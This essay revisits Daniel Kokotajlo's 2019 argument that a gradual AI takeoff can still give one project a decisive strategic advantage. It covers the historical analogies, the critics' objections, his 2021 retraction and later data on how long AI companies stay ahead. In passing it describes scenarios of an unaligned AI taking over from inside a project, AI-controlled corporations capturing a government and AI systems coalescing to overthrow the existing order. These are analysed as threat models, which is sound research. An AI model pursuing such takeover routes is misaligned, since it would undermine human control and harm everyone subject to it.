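# "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage": Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 argument revisited

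## The 2019 post and how large a lead would be decisive

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* is an essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo about whether gradual progress in artificial intelligence would keep power widely distributed. It appeared on 23 August 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and the research group AI Impacts republished it that September.

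A soft takeoff is a transition to advanced AI through continuous, widely shared progress, without a sudden jump inside one laboratory. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological or other lead that would let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not the holder tries. Kokotajlo argued that a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, which many people in the field thought it ruled out.

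The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people could then shape the world alone. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of self-improving AI, are associated with an older picture of how this might happen. In that picture, one project builds a single AI that improves itself in an accelerating feedback loop (an "intelligence explosion"), and the project ends up far ahead of everyone else.

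By 2019 Kokotajlo had heard people dismiss that picture several times. They said that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that a single project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They thought the better guide was the Industrial Revolution, in which growth was continuous and many factions shared in it by trading and stealing technology. On this view, the leader will always have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and they will form coalitions against it, so nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate.

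Those who held this view often cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Kokotajlo had just heard describe the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast. He expects "merely very powerful" AI to come some years before "incredibly powerful" AI, in a passage that commenters quoted under *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The earlier systems might already raise world output growth to something like 50%, and the later ones to 100%. Christiano treats growth as an indicator of other effects, including large military advantages.

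Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's slogan for the sake of argument but disputes what people infer from it. If the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo estimates at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI system will at some point be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it uses that ability. The 30% is a judgement, not a calculated figure, and Kokotajlo calls the whole case an argument by analogy, at best "one argument among many".

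Kokotajlo worried less about ambitious people than about an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, which might take over the world from inside the leading project. A project that aligned its AI might also be able to take over the world but choose not to. It could, for example, use its capabilities to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects to build artificial general intelligence. In both cases it matters a good deal whether one project can get that far ahead.

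### Thirty years at industrial pace

The essay bases its estimate of how large a lead would be decisive on two claims about the past 300 years. Claim 1A is that on several occasions the most powerful state would have rated at least 400 Elo points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Claim 1B, which doesn't use ratings, is that on several occasions one state was capable of taking over the entire world of 30 years earlier.

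Elo ratings come from chess. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 400-point gap gives 10/11, or about 91%, which Kokotajlo rounds to a 90% chance of winning. He applies the same scale to war. He rates the Axis powers of 1941 roughly 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them about a 15% chance of winning. He puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. He also compares states across time, rating the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of around 1910, and asks the reader to imagine the havoc if the entire country were teleported back 29 years.

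The odds here specify how strong a historical opinion is, but they add no evidence for it. Chess ratings are calculated from games that people have played, whereas forces from 1939 have never fought forces from 1910. The advanced state must be a ten-to-one favourite against everyone else at once, which is a harder test than beating its nearest rival.

Kokotajlo's evidence is mostly military. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. Those steamships were obsolete a decade or so later, and the pattern continued through the Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, into the modern era. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one ship of the new type could defeat the combined fleets of the old. Air power followed a similar course. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer side would keep winning until it ran out of ammunition.

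The ship and aircraft examples show superiority in only one kind of fighting, and a navy that can sink any ship may still be unable to control a continent. The colonial cases come closer to Claim 1B because they concern territory. Small, technologically advanced nations regularly beat large empires, and a handful of them divided up most of the world. Kokotajlo reckons that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted, and that the same was true 40 years earlier and 40 years later. He concludes that a power that was also 30 years ahead of the other great powers could have taken over the world.

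That last inference requires a specific number of years, which the colonial record does not provide. The gap between Britain and the societies it conquered was not a measured 30 years, and in industrial terms it was often much wider. Conquest across such a gap shows that some lead is enough, but the figure of 30 years rests on the ships, the aircraft and the thought experiment about Germany. A commenter on the essay also doubted how much the naval example proves. In the battleship era, they said, a better design did not seem to confer a particularly large advantage, because every country with the necessary shipyards switched to the new type and the arms race restarted from scratch.

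### From thirty years to a few months

Claim 2 applies the figure to AI. If a 30-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, then a 3-year lead should be enough at 10 times that pace, and a lead of 0.3 years, a little under four months, at 100 times. On this view, a leader's power depends on how much technological change separates it from the others, and the same change takes less time when progress is faster.

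Kokotajlo wrote *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* in January 2021 to retract a later step of the argument, but the review keeps this step and explains its basis more fully. A 30-year lead was probably too small to be decisive for much of human history, but probably large enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo conjectures from this that the lead required shrinks in proportion to the speedup in technological progress.

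Two rough observations can support the direction of that trend, but they cannot establish that the relation is proportional. Kokotajlo agreed when a reader raised this under the review, saying that the range of 0.3 to 3 years was a guess and that he would welcome data confirming that the required lead had fallen in proportion as the rate of new ideas rose. Proportionality would fail if some of the steps between an invention and its use did not speed up. One commenter on the original essay noted that a company that shares a breakthrough with its government must still wait while somebody builds the ships or aircraft or, with AI, trains systems for particular purposes and perhaps adds hardware. If that takes six months whatever the general pace, a four-month lead will run out before it has any effect.

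In Claims 1A and 1B, a 30-year lead would have sufficed "on several occasions", but in Claim 2 it is normally enough. The post also gives no argument for this generalization, although a conclusion of only 30% leaves some room for a gap like this.

The table converts several leads into their industrial-era equivalents, with the speed-up at which each would match 30 years.

| Lead in clock time | Equivalent at 10x | Equivalent at 100x | Speed-up needed to equal 30 years |
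|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years | 10x |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 30x |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 60x |
| 0.3 years | 3 years | 30 years | 100x |

The essay gets one of these rows wrong. In its closing scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead of the second-best, but its lead shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff. Kokotajlo equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. The correct range is 5 to 50 years, since 15 to 150 would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The printed range is half of the 30 to 300 years that the essay correctly gives for a three-year lead, which may explain the error.

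The correction matters because the scenario is meant to show an ordinary lead becoming decisive. A six-month lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then. If the speed-up is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10x and 100x on a logarithmic scale, six months is enough about 22% of the time, compared with about 70% under the printed figures. A lead that stayed at one year would be enough about half the time. Kokotajlo described the scenario as "perhaps still not probable", and the corrected figures support that caution.

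### Fuel, Afghanistan and the difference between winning and ruling

The essay drew a long discussion, and some of the most concrete criticism came from a commenter who argued that if the Germany of 1939 were moved to 1910, its ability to make war would collapse almost at once. Germany had gone to war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish its conquests, and until 1941 it relied on trade with the Soviet Union that Tsarist Russia could not have matched. Kokotajlo replied that the army would overrun western Europe before the economy gave out and then live off its industry, or else spend a year or two reorganising and then conquer the world. The commenter answered that the Europe of 1910 could not produce enough fuel and steel either. Europe would fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but the tanks would run out of petrol. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right, and claimed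 to be only "an armchair general".

The commenter also cited *Supplying War*, Martin van Creveld's history of military logistics. In the commenter's summary, European armies before the First World War supplied themselves largely by foraging and capturing enemy equipment. After that, guns and railways were too specialised for an army to simply use what it captured. Advanced forces therefore depend on an advanced economy, and whoever is ahead may need things that nobody else makes.

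This seriously weakens the illustration but does less damage to the premise. Time travel cuts Germany off from every supplier of its own day, but an AI project with a lead would still buy chips and electricity from the same firms as its competitors. It would face a problem like Germany's with fuel only if those firms refused to sell to it, or if its advantage lay in software while its plans required machines that do not yet exist.

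The same commenter offered the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as a close approximation of a 30-year gap, since most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The United States had an overwhelming advantage in arms and in nearly everything else, but the commenter judged the invasion a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about the case, but neither he nor the commenter was sure what it implied for AI. The commenter took it mainly as a reason for caution, because in practice it is hard to separate a power's capabilities from its goals.

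Claim 1A concerns the odds of winning a war, and Claim 1B concerns taking over the world. Bostrom's definition requires complete domination, which includes governing people who do not wish to be governed. Afghanistan suggests that a state could satisfy 1A against a given opponent and still fall short of 1B. But colonial history has many examples of small garrisons ruling large populations for generations, so 1B remains defensible as a claim about what is possible, though a 400-point advantage is weaker evidence for it than the essay assumes.

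The commenter also suggested that two parties might hold a decisive advantage at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union each held an arsenal large enough to cause extinction. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but it fits the definition badly because those arsenals gave each side the power to destroy the other, but not to rule it.

### How large the leader is to begin with

The historical cases so far all involve states, and most involve great powers, but the essay's conclusion is about an AI project. A commenter pointed out that the time it takes to grow into a decisive advantage depends on an entity's starting size. A large country with an eighth of world output needs three doublings to match the whole, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year, about 1/100,000 of world output, needs nearly seventeen. The 30-year figure gives no indication of how the project would get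 through the first fourteen.

Kokotajlo first answered that the essay was about a large country growing fast with AI, and that this would still count. The commenter thought that version was true but of little interest, since anything already almost as large as the world commonly has that sort of advantage. For example, everyone on Earth except one person could take over if they wished. The commenter thought the distinctive worry about AI was that something tiny might do it. Another participant asked why that should be the only worry, given how much harm would follow if AI let the United States do to the world what Britain did in the nineteenth century.

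But Kokotajlo also made the stronger claim that a corporation or a rogue AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he defended it with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, by Kokotajlo's estimate, and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro did the same in Peru soon afterwards, which makes luck a poor explanation. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk Kokotajlo gave later, presented such cases as a corrective to a simplistic model of military takeovers, in which whoever takes over must first have more power than everyone else combined.

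Critics of the precedent point out that disease ravaged the American empires as the Spaniards advanced. Kokotajlo replies that disease did nothing for Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized strongholds around the Indian Ocean in the same period. That is a fair answer to the claim that disease explains everything. Cortés's success also helps answer the objection about size, since it shows that a small share of income need not prevent a conquest. But nobody can say how many years ahead of Mexico Spain was, only that the gap was certainly far more than 30, so the essay still has no figure for how long a lead a small entity would need.

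Kokotajlo granted part of this, agreeing that the 30 years should be shorter for large entities and longer for small ones, though he didn't know by how much. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world if sent back to 1920, but that this was "less clear" for 1970. Another commenter noted that replacing the country with a company changes the analogy in further ways. An aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years might be able to build very little, because it relies on other firms for materials and parts. Similarly, an AI company might be the equivalent of 30 years ahead in software but nowhere near that far ahead in the hardware it runs on. The commenter still thought the essay's claims held.

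A modest advantage in AI can also be worth more to those who are already strong. One participant imagined a system that was not superintelligent but chose targets in a nuclear war well enough to add 1,000 Elo points to whichever side used it. Many companies might be able to build it, but only the United States, Russia or China would have a large enough arsenal to benefit from it, and even they would probably be unwilling to strike first. If AI works like that, the largest states would gain the most from a lead, and a company's best way to gain power would be to work through one of them.

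Kokotajlo later described the danger in similar terms. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* sets out a scenario in which a corporation, probably already controlled by AIs it had built or bought, uses advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, rather than war. Christiano's doubts were about companies. He had agreed in the comments that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

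The two of them nearly agreed that, for great powers, a lead of a few years or less could be decisive in a fast enough world. Nobody knows how large a lead a company would need. It doesn't follow in either case that anyone will have such a lead. Kokotajlo acknowledges that throughout the industrial era there were always at least a few states at the front, and that they kept each other in check. He still has to explain how a single project could get months or years ahead and stay there while everyone else was speeding up too.

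## Whether a lead would last: objections and retraction, 2019–2021

People who doubted that a project could get that far ahead usually told Kokotajlo that it would have to out-innovate everyone else combined, since the rest of the world would be going through an intelligence explosion too. He answered with a toy model in which a project can widen its lead while making only a small share of the world's discoveries.

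In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all published ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas available. Its lead over the second-best project grows as long as it adds to its hoard faster than that project does.

Suppose that ten projects each hoard half of their discoveries, and that the leader makes 11 discoveries a year while each of the others makes 10. The leader makes only about a ninth of all discoveries, but it can use 56 new ones a year, compared with 55.5 for each rival. Its advantage grows by only half a discovery a year, or about three days' progress. The model therefore answers the objection about outproducing the world, but it doesn't show that a lead would reach months or years. The leader would have to find or hoard far more than its rivals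 to get that far ahead.

Kokotajlo expected acceleration to be the deciding factor. A project with more ideas should also discover new ones faster. The simple model leaves this out, but he thought that adding it would widen the gap very quickly. He later withdrew this step of the argument. In 2019 the discussion was mostly about whether a hoard of ideas could stay secret and who would pay for it.

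### Keeping the secrets and paying the bills

Claim 3 of the essay is that leaks and successful spying will not speed up by 10 to 100 times along with everything else. Kokotajlo expected them to become only a little more common than in 2019, because human nature would stay the same and people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. New technology might make spying easier or harder, and he was not very confident which.

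Kokotajlo's example was the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had spies inside it but still took four more years to make a bomb. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but was less successful because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo argued that this was because much more leaks from a whole economy than from a single AI project, and the leaks continue for decades.

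Claim 3 helps the leader more at the top of Christiano's range than at the bottom. If a rival steals everything about once a year, a leader at 100 times the industrial pace still has time between thefts to build the 0.3-year lead that Claim 2 requires. At 10 times the pace, it needs a three-year lead, which a yearly theft would prevent. A thief must also learn to use what was stolen. One commenter doubted that 3 years, let alone 0.3, would be long enough to learn to use a leader's source code as skilfully as the leader could. Another expected learning to speed up with everything else, because AI could automate much of the testing and tuning, but agreed that engineers might still need time to develop intuition for the design.

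Claim 4 is about the income a project gives up by hoarding its ideas instead of selling them. Kokotajlo argued that faster progress would not make investors 10 to 100 times less patient. By his account, DeepMind, Google's sister company, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

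Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum, doubted that this patience would last through a boom. If AI research were making the economy grow that fast, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into it, perhaps mostly for hardware, and even Google could not spend that much without earning something soon. But Wei Dai also offered Kokotajlo a better argument. A company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search algorithms. An AI company could sell services, with some controls to stop customers from using them for AI research, and keep the underlying software to itself.

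Kokotajlo welcomed the suggestion, which removes much of the need for Claim 4. A company that sells services can earn income while keeping its methods secret, so its investors don't need to be patient. But it must ensure that customers can't work out the method from the results.

### What a hoarder gives up

Christiano's objections went further, as he thought the model misdescribed how companies get ideas. Most projects rely heavily on other people's private innovations, which they get through trade. A company lets others use its inventions because they pay for them, and it spends the money on developing more. A project that refuses to trade has only its own hoard and the public ideas, while its competitors have the public ideas and paid access to one another's hoards.

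Christiano argued that even if every idea were public, a project would still need physical capital, which it would have to buy from the rest of the economy. He expected most progress in AI to come from computing power, energy, data and other software, and relatively little from the insights of a few gifted people. A hoarder would fall behind in all of these as its income fell behind. If a company's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could sell its products and grow until it was a large part of the world economy.

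Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could take over the world by selling things, because a company that grew so conspicuously would sooner or later be taxed, nationalised or copied. He accepted that hoarding technology is a losing strategy in the long run, but thought a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage before then. Militaries routinely hoard technology, and some companies do so even in very competitive industries. He thought a project that seemed a few years from human-level AI would easily find rich backers.

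In a fast boom, however, a backer who could afford the leading project one year might be poor relative to the others three years later. Kokotajlo came to see this as the main point of the objection, and he conceded that a hoarder's lead would shrink along with its share of the funding. He suggested that a government could get around this by letting publicly available AI technology enrich the whole economy, then using tax revenue to fund a secret project whose budget would grow as fast as the economy.

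This fits Christiano's view that a major power might pull ahead but a company hardly could. He pointed out that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of world spending and would look more like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo replied that he meant only a project with more computing power than any other single project. Christiano thought this, too, implied an enormous market failure if economies of scale mattered so much, because the market should have concentrated far more of the world's computing power in one place.

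They also disagreed about whether the followers could combine against the leader. Christiano expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, and saw no reason it would be hard to form. Kokotajlo thought a group so large could not keep its research from the leader, because some member would always leak or sell it. A coalition that did keep its secrets would have to concentrate control in a few hands, which would make it another candidate for a decisive advantage. He thought two or three blocs of nearly equal strength were more likely than one alliance of everyone else.

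The asymmetry in leaking is plausible, but it doesn't answer the point about trade. The coalition's members can benefit from one another's work without keeping secrets from the leader. They only need to charge for it, and a leader that sells nothing will find it harder and harder to pay.

In November 2019 Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong, the discussion site linked to the Alignment Forum, for examples of companies or research projects about three or more years ahead of their nearest competitors. He didn't want niches where nobody else cared to compete. He most wanted statistics, but nobody provided any. One person suggested Google, because they thought even a rival with unlimited money would need more than three years to match its search engine. Another suggested Xerox PARC, the research centre that developed much of the personal computer in the 1970s and early 1980s, and a third said that a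 few specialists were more than ten years ahead in a branch of computational topology.

Several of the answers came with a warning that it is often hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one that has gone in a direction nobody else values. NASA's 50-year lead in landing people on the Moon may be an example of the second. Of the nominees, Google fits Wei Dai's account well, since it earns money from a method it doesn't disclose. PARC fits Christiano's, since its researchers each had a computer on their desk before almost anyone else did, but PARC could no longer stay ahead of what ordinary customers could buy once the industry was mass-producing personal computers. A handful of such cases shows that long leads exist, but not how often they occur. In 2021, Kokotajlo still described leads of 0.3 to 3 years as "reasonably common", though he admitted that he had not looked into the matter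 in detail.

### Two cars and a wind

Kokotajlo had promised an improved version of the essay, but while working on his reply to the critics he found a mistake that none of them had noticed. As he explained in his self-review of January 2021, he had conflated two measures of a lead. An ideas lead is the number of extra discoveries the leader can use, and a clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a clock-time lead of a given length requires ten times as many hoarded ideas.

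He compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the first car is still three seconds ahead at the top. Distance corresponds to the ideas lead and seconds to the clock-time lead, so acceleration alone widens the ideas lead without changing the clock-time lead.

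Real projects share some of their ideas. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader gets 10% of its new ideas in-house and 90% from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind supplying 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushing the car behind just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

Suppose the industrial pace is 10 new ideas a year, so that 30 hoarded ideas are a 3-year lead. If the pace rises to 100 a year and the hoard stays the same, the lead shrinks to 0.3 years. Claim 2 requires a 3-year lead at 10 times the industrial pace, which is now 300 ideas, and the leader still has only 30. Kokotajlo's comparison is that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth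 century.

Kokotajlo did not work out how far a lead would shrink. The calculation that follows is an addition to his model, not part of it. Let the pace of discovery grow at a constant rate *g*, and let the leader hoard a share *s* of all new ideas while the follower can use all the rest. In the long run the follower has 1 − *s* times as many ideas as the leader. Its stock grows at rate *g*, so it reaches the leader's present position after a time *t* for which (1 − *s*)e^(*gt*) = 1. The clock-time lead therefore settles at

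*t* = −ln(1 − *s*) / *g*

whatever it was at the start. If the pace rises tenfold every three years, *g* is about 0.77. A leader that hoards 10% of new ideas ends up about 0.14 years ahead, or seven weeks. One that hoards 30% ends up about 0.46 years ahead, or five and a half months.

Claim 2 requires a lead of 3 years at 10 times the industrial pace and 0.3 years at 100 times. A seven-week lead is too short anywhere in that range. A lead of five and a half months becomes enough at about 65 times the industrial pace, which such a takeoff would reach after about five and a half years. To hold a 3-year lead at 10 times the pace, the leader would have to hoard 90% of everything discovered.

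Kokotajlo guessed in the review that even a takeoff lasting several years might be uneven, and that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. On the assumptions above, 30% is enough only in the upper part of Christiano's range. The company would also have to keep all of that research secret, because anything it published or lost to spies would no longer count towards its share. The result also depends on how quickly the pace rises. If a tenfold rise took ten years instead of three, hoarding 30% would give a lead of about a year and a half, which would be enough at about 20 times the industrial pace or faster.

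One commenter asked whether the mistake mattered, suggesting that the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas, which keeps growing. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe", called his own model "a bit janky", and thought there was probably a better one based on ideas.

Claim 2 already implies such a model. If the required time shrinks in exact proportion to the speed-up, the required number of ideas stays constant, at 300 in the example. The table shows how a leader with 30 hoarded ideas would fare against that requirement, with the pace again rising tenfold every three years.

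| Pace | New ideas a year | Lead that Claim 2 requires | Ideas lead if the leader hoards 10% | Ideas lead if the leader hoards 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial (start) | 10 | 30 years = 300 ideas | 30 | 30 |
| 10x (after 3 years) | 100 | 3 years = 300 ideas | 42 | 65 |
| 100x (after 6 years) | 1,000 | 0.3 years = 300 ideas | 159 | 417 |

Counting in ideas gives nearly the same answer as counting in time. The commenter is right that a leader that keeps hoarding will eventually reach 300, but it may not do so before the takeoff ends. If progress levelled off at 10 times the industrial pace, a leader that hoards 30% would need almost eight more years, and one that hoards 10% would need about 26. Christiano's objections about income and trade would apply in full over a period that long.

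### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that, as the essay's title says, a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but he said his argument now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is spread, the more the automatic shrinking of leads works against any one project. He stood by Claim 2 and the view that small groups often gain control of large institutions.

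He also admitted he was confused, because leads should dwindle under his model, yet he read history as full of rapid takeovers, with power becoming more concentrated over time. He thought one man might have come to rule the world in the twentieth century if events had gone a little differently. If he is right about the history, the model leaves out something important. The capture of institutions is an obvious candidate because it doesn't depend on having more ideas than everyone else.

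Kokotajlo also kept part of Claim 3. A commenter suggested that technology might speed up abruptly while the social side of leaking and spying lagged behind, making ideas easier to hoard than in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed, and predicted that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past, but he couldn't tell whether this effect would outweigh the shrinking of leads.

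By then Kokotajlo was less interested in the question. He had begun to think in terms of points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome, whether or not anyone yet had the power to take over. He thought the most plausible disaster was that many powerful AI systems would join together and overthrow the existing order. Such a coalition could form across many projects even if none of them was far ahead.

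The self-review was also part of LessWrong's annual vote on the best posts of an earlier year, and in it Kokotajlo advised against including his own post. Another reviewer disagreed, arguing that the flaw did not undermine the core claim, that the new conclusion was within the uncertainty Kokotajlo had expressed, and that most of the discussion had been about other parts of the essay. This reviewer was writing to a deadline and was still in conversation with Kokotajlo. Others praised the questions the post raised but did not accept all of its answers.

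In *2019 Review*, Raymond Arnold and Oliver Habryka (2021) reported that 88 voters had judged 116 posts. A post needed only two nominations and one review to be eligible, so being on the ballot was not an endorsement. Among the 61 voters with the highest standing on the site, Kokotajlo's essay tied for 86th place, while Christiano's *What failure looks like* came first. Some voters said they had skipped posts on AI because they couldn't judge them, but a commenter found that the AI posts had received about as many nonzero votes as the others.

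The resulting book, *The Engines of Cognition*, whose contents Ben Pace listed in *Book Launch* (2021), does not include the essay. The Alignment Forum copy now opens with a note about the mistake that directs readers to the review. The copy on the AI Impacts site does not open with one, and in it Kokotajlo still promises a significantly improved version within two weeks.

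## Leads, copying and secrecy among AI companies, 2023–2026

When Kokotajlo asked for statistics on technological leads in 2019, nobody had any. They now exist for AI companies, and can be used to check the scenario at the end of his essay, in which a project about a year ahead of the second-best becomes secretive and relies on investors for funding.

Only one model since 2023 has had a lead of about that length. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, no model surpassed it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4 throughout that time. The next longest lead, which OpenAI's o1 held from December 2024, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

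### What Epoch counts

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch measures a lead by counting the days from the release of a model that beat every earlier one to the release of the next model to do so.

Any increase counts, however small. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch re-estimates its scores whenever it adds benchmarks, and a later re-estimate put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead.

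Epoch also counts models rather than companies, so its median of seven weeks understates how long one company can stay in front. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, which kept the company in front for 194 days, until Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI regained the lead three weeks later and held it for 216 days with four successive models. But a company can stay in front by releasing a new model whenever a rival gets close, so time in front is not the same as a clock-time lead. The 98 days of o1 do count as a clock-time lead, because a rival ended them.

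Kokotajlo's 2021 correction implies that a lead in time should shrink when progress speeds up, as it did between GPT-4 and o1. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If OpenAI's advantage in points had stayed the same, this alone would have cut its lead from 352 days to about 190. The lead actually fell to 98 days, so faster progress doesn't explain the whole drop. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests, based on Epoch's chart, that either GPT-4 was an outlier at its launch or competition has become much fiercer since. Both may be true, and two leads are too few to show how much each contributed.

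Gaps between countries have been longer than gaps between the leading companies. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no more than one point better than that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached the level of GPT-4. Applying the same rule to Epoch's later scores gives a gap of about five months in May 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max.

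Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks even six months may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their makers cannot see in advance.

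The newest figures come from a different index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trailed the first closed model on sale to match its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The table compares these figures with the 30 industrial-era years that Claim 2 requires.

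| Lead | Length | Measured by | Speed-up needed to equal 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over all rivals, 2023–24 | 352 days | Epoch AI | 31x |
| o1 over all rivals, 2024–25 | 98 days | Epoch AI | 112x |
| American over Chinese models, average for 2023–25 | 7 months | Epoch AI | 51x |
| Closed over open-weight models, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI | 90x |
| Closed models over Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka | 118x |

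A lead like GPT-4's, if it survived the acceleration, would be enough over most of Christiano's range of 10x to 100x. The average American lead over China would be enough in the upper half of that range, and a lead like o1's would not be enough anywhere in it.

### Four months or eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored a record 174 on Epoch's index. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equalled a little over four months of progress. But on 17 November, eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names them as the top two models on the index.

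The four months measure the size of the step, because that is how long the field would normally take to climb from 169 to 174. The eight days depend on how far along OpenAI already was when Anthropic published. Nobody trains a frontier model in eight days, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished, and the gap reflects the companies' release schedules more than a difference in what they knew. A company can take a large step and still have almost no clock-time lead if its rival is about to take the same one.

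The two measures agreed for GPT-4. Epoch AI puts it about 7 points above GPT-3.5, or nearly eleven months of progress at 8 points a year, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Rivals took eleven and a half months to pass it. The measures most likely agreed because no other company had anything comparable close to release in March 2023.

Whether OpenAI caught up in November 2026 also depends on which index is used. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index. On the related index that Raschka used, Fable 5.2 was still ahead on 3 December, 24 days after its release. When a lead is only a few points, the choice of tests can determine which company holds it.

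### How followers catch up

DeepSeek's R1 is the most clearly dated case of a follower learning from published results. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI published the results and said in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, but it kept the details private and hid most of the model's reasoning from customers.

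The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. In Epoch AI's published scores, R1 was the first model from another company to pass o1-preview, scoring 139 against 135 for o1-preview and 142 for the full o1. Raschka also finds a lag of 130 days, using a different set of tests. OpenAI's secrecy about its method therefore protected its lead for about four months. A follower who knows that something works, and roughly why, can skip most of the dead ends. DeepSeek then published its own method along with the weights, so the next followers did not have to work out the method themselves.

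A company can also learn from a competitor by becoming its customer. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations come from rivals, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the followers' progress came from distillation.

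If the accusations are right, distillation is a problem for Claim 3, the assumption that leaks will not speed up along with everything else. A rival needs no spies and can collect answers as fast as the model produces them, and a better model gives better answers to train on. Distillation also exposes a weakness in Wei Dai's suggestion that a company sell services while hiding its methods, since a rival may be able to copy much of what a model does without learning how its maker built it.

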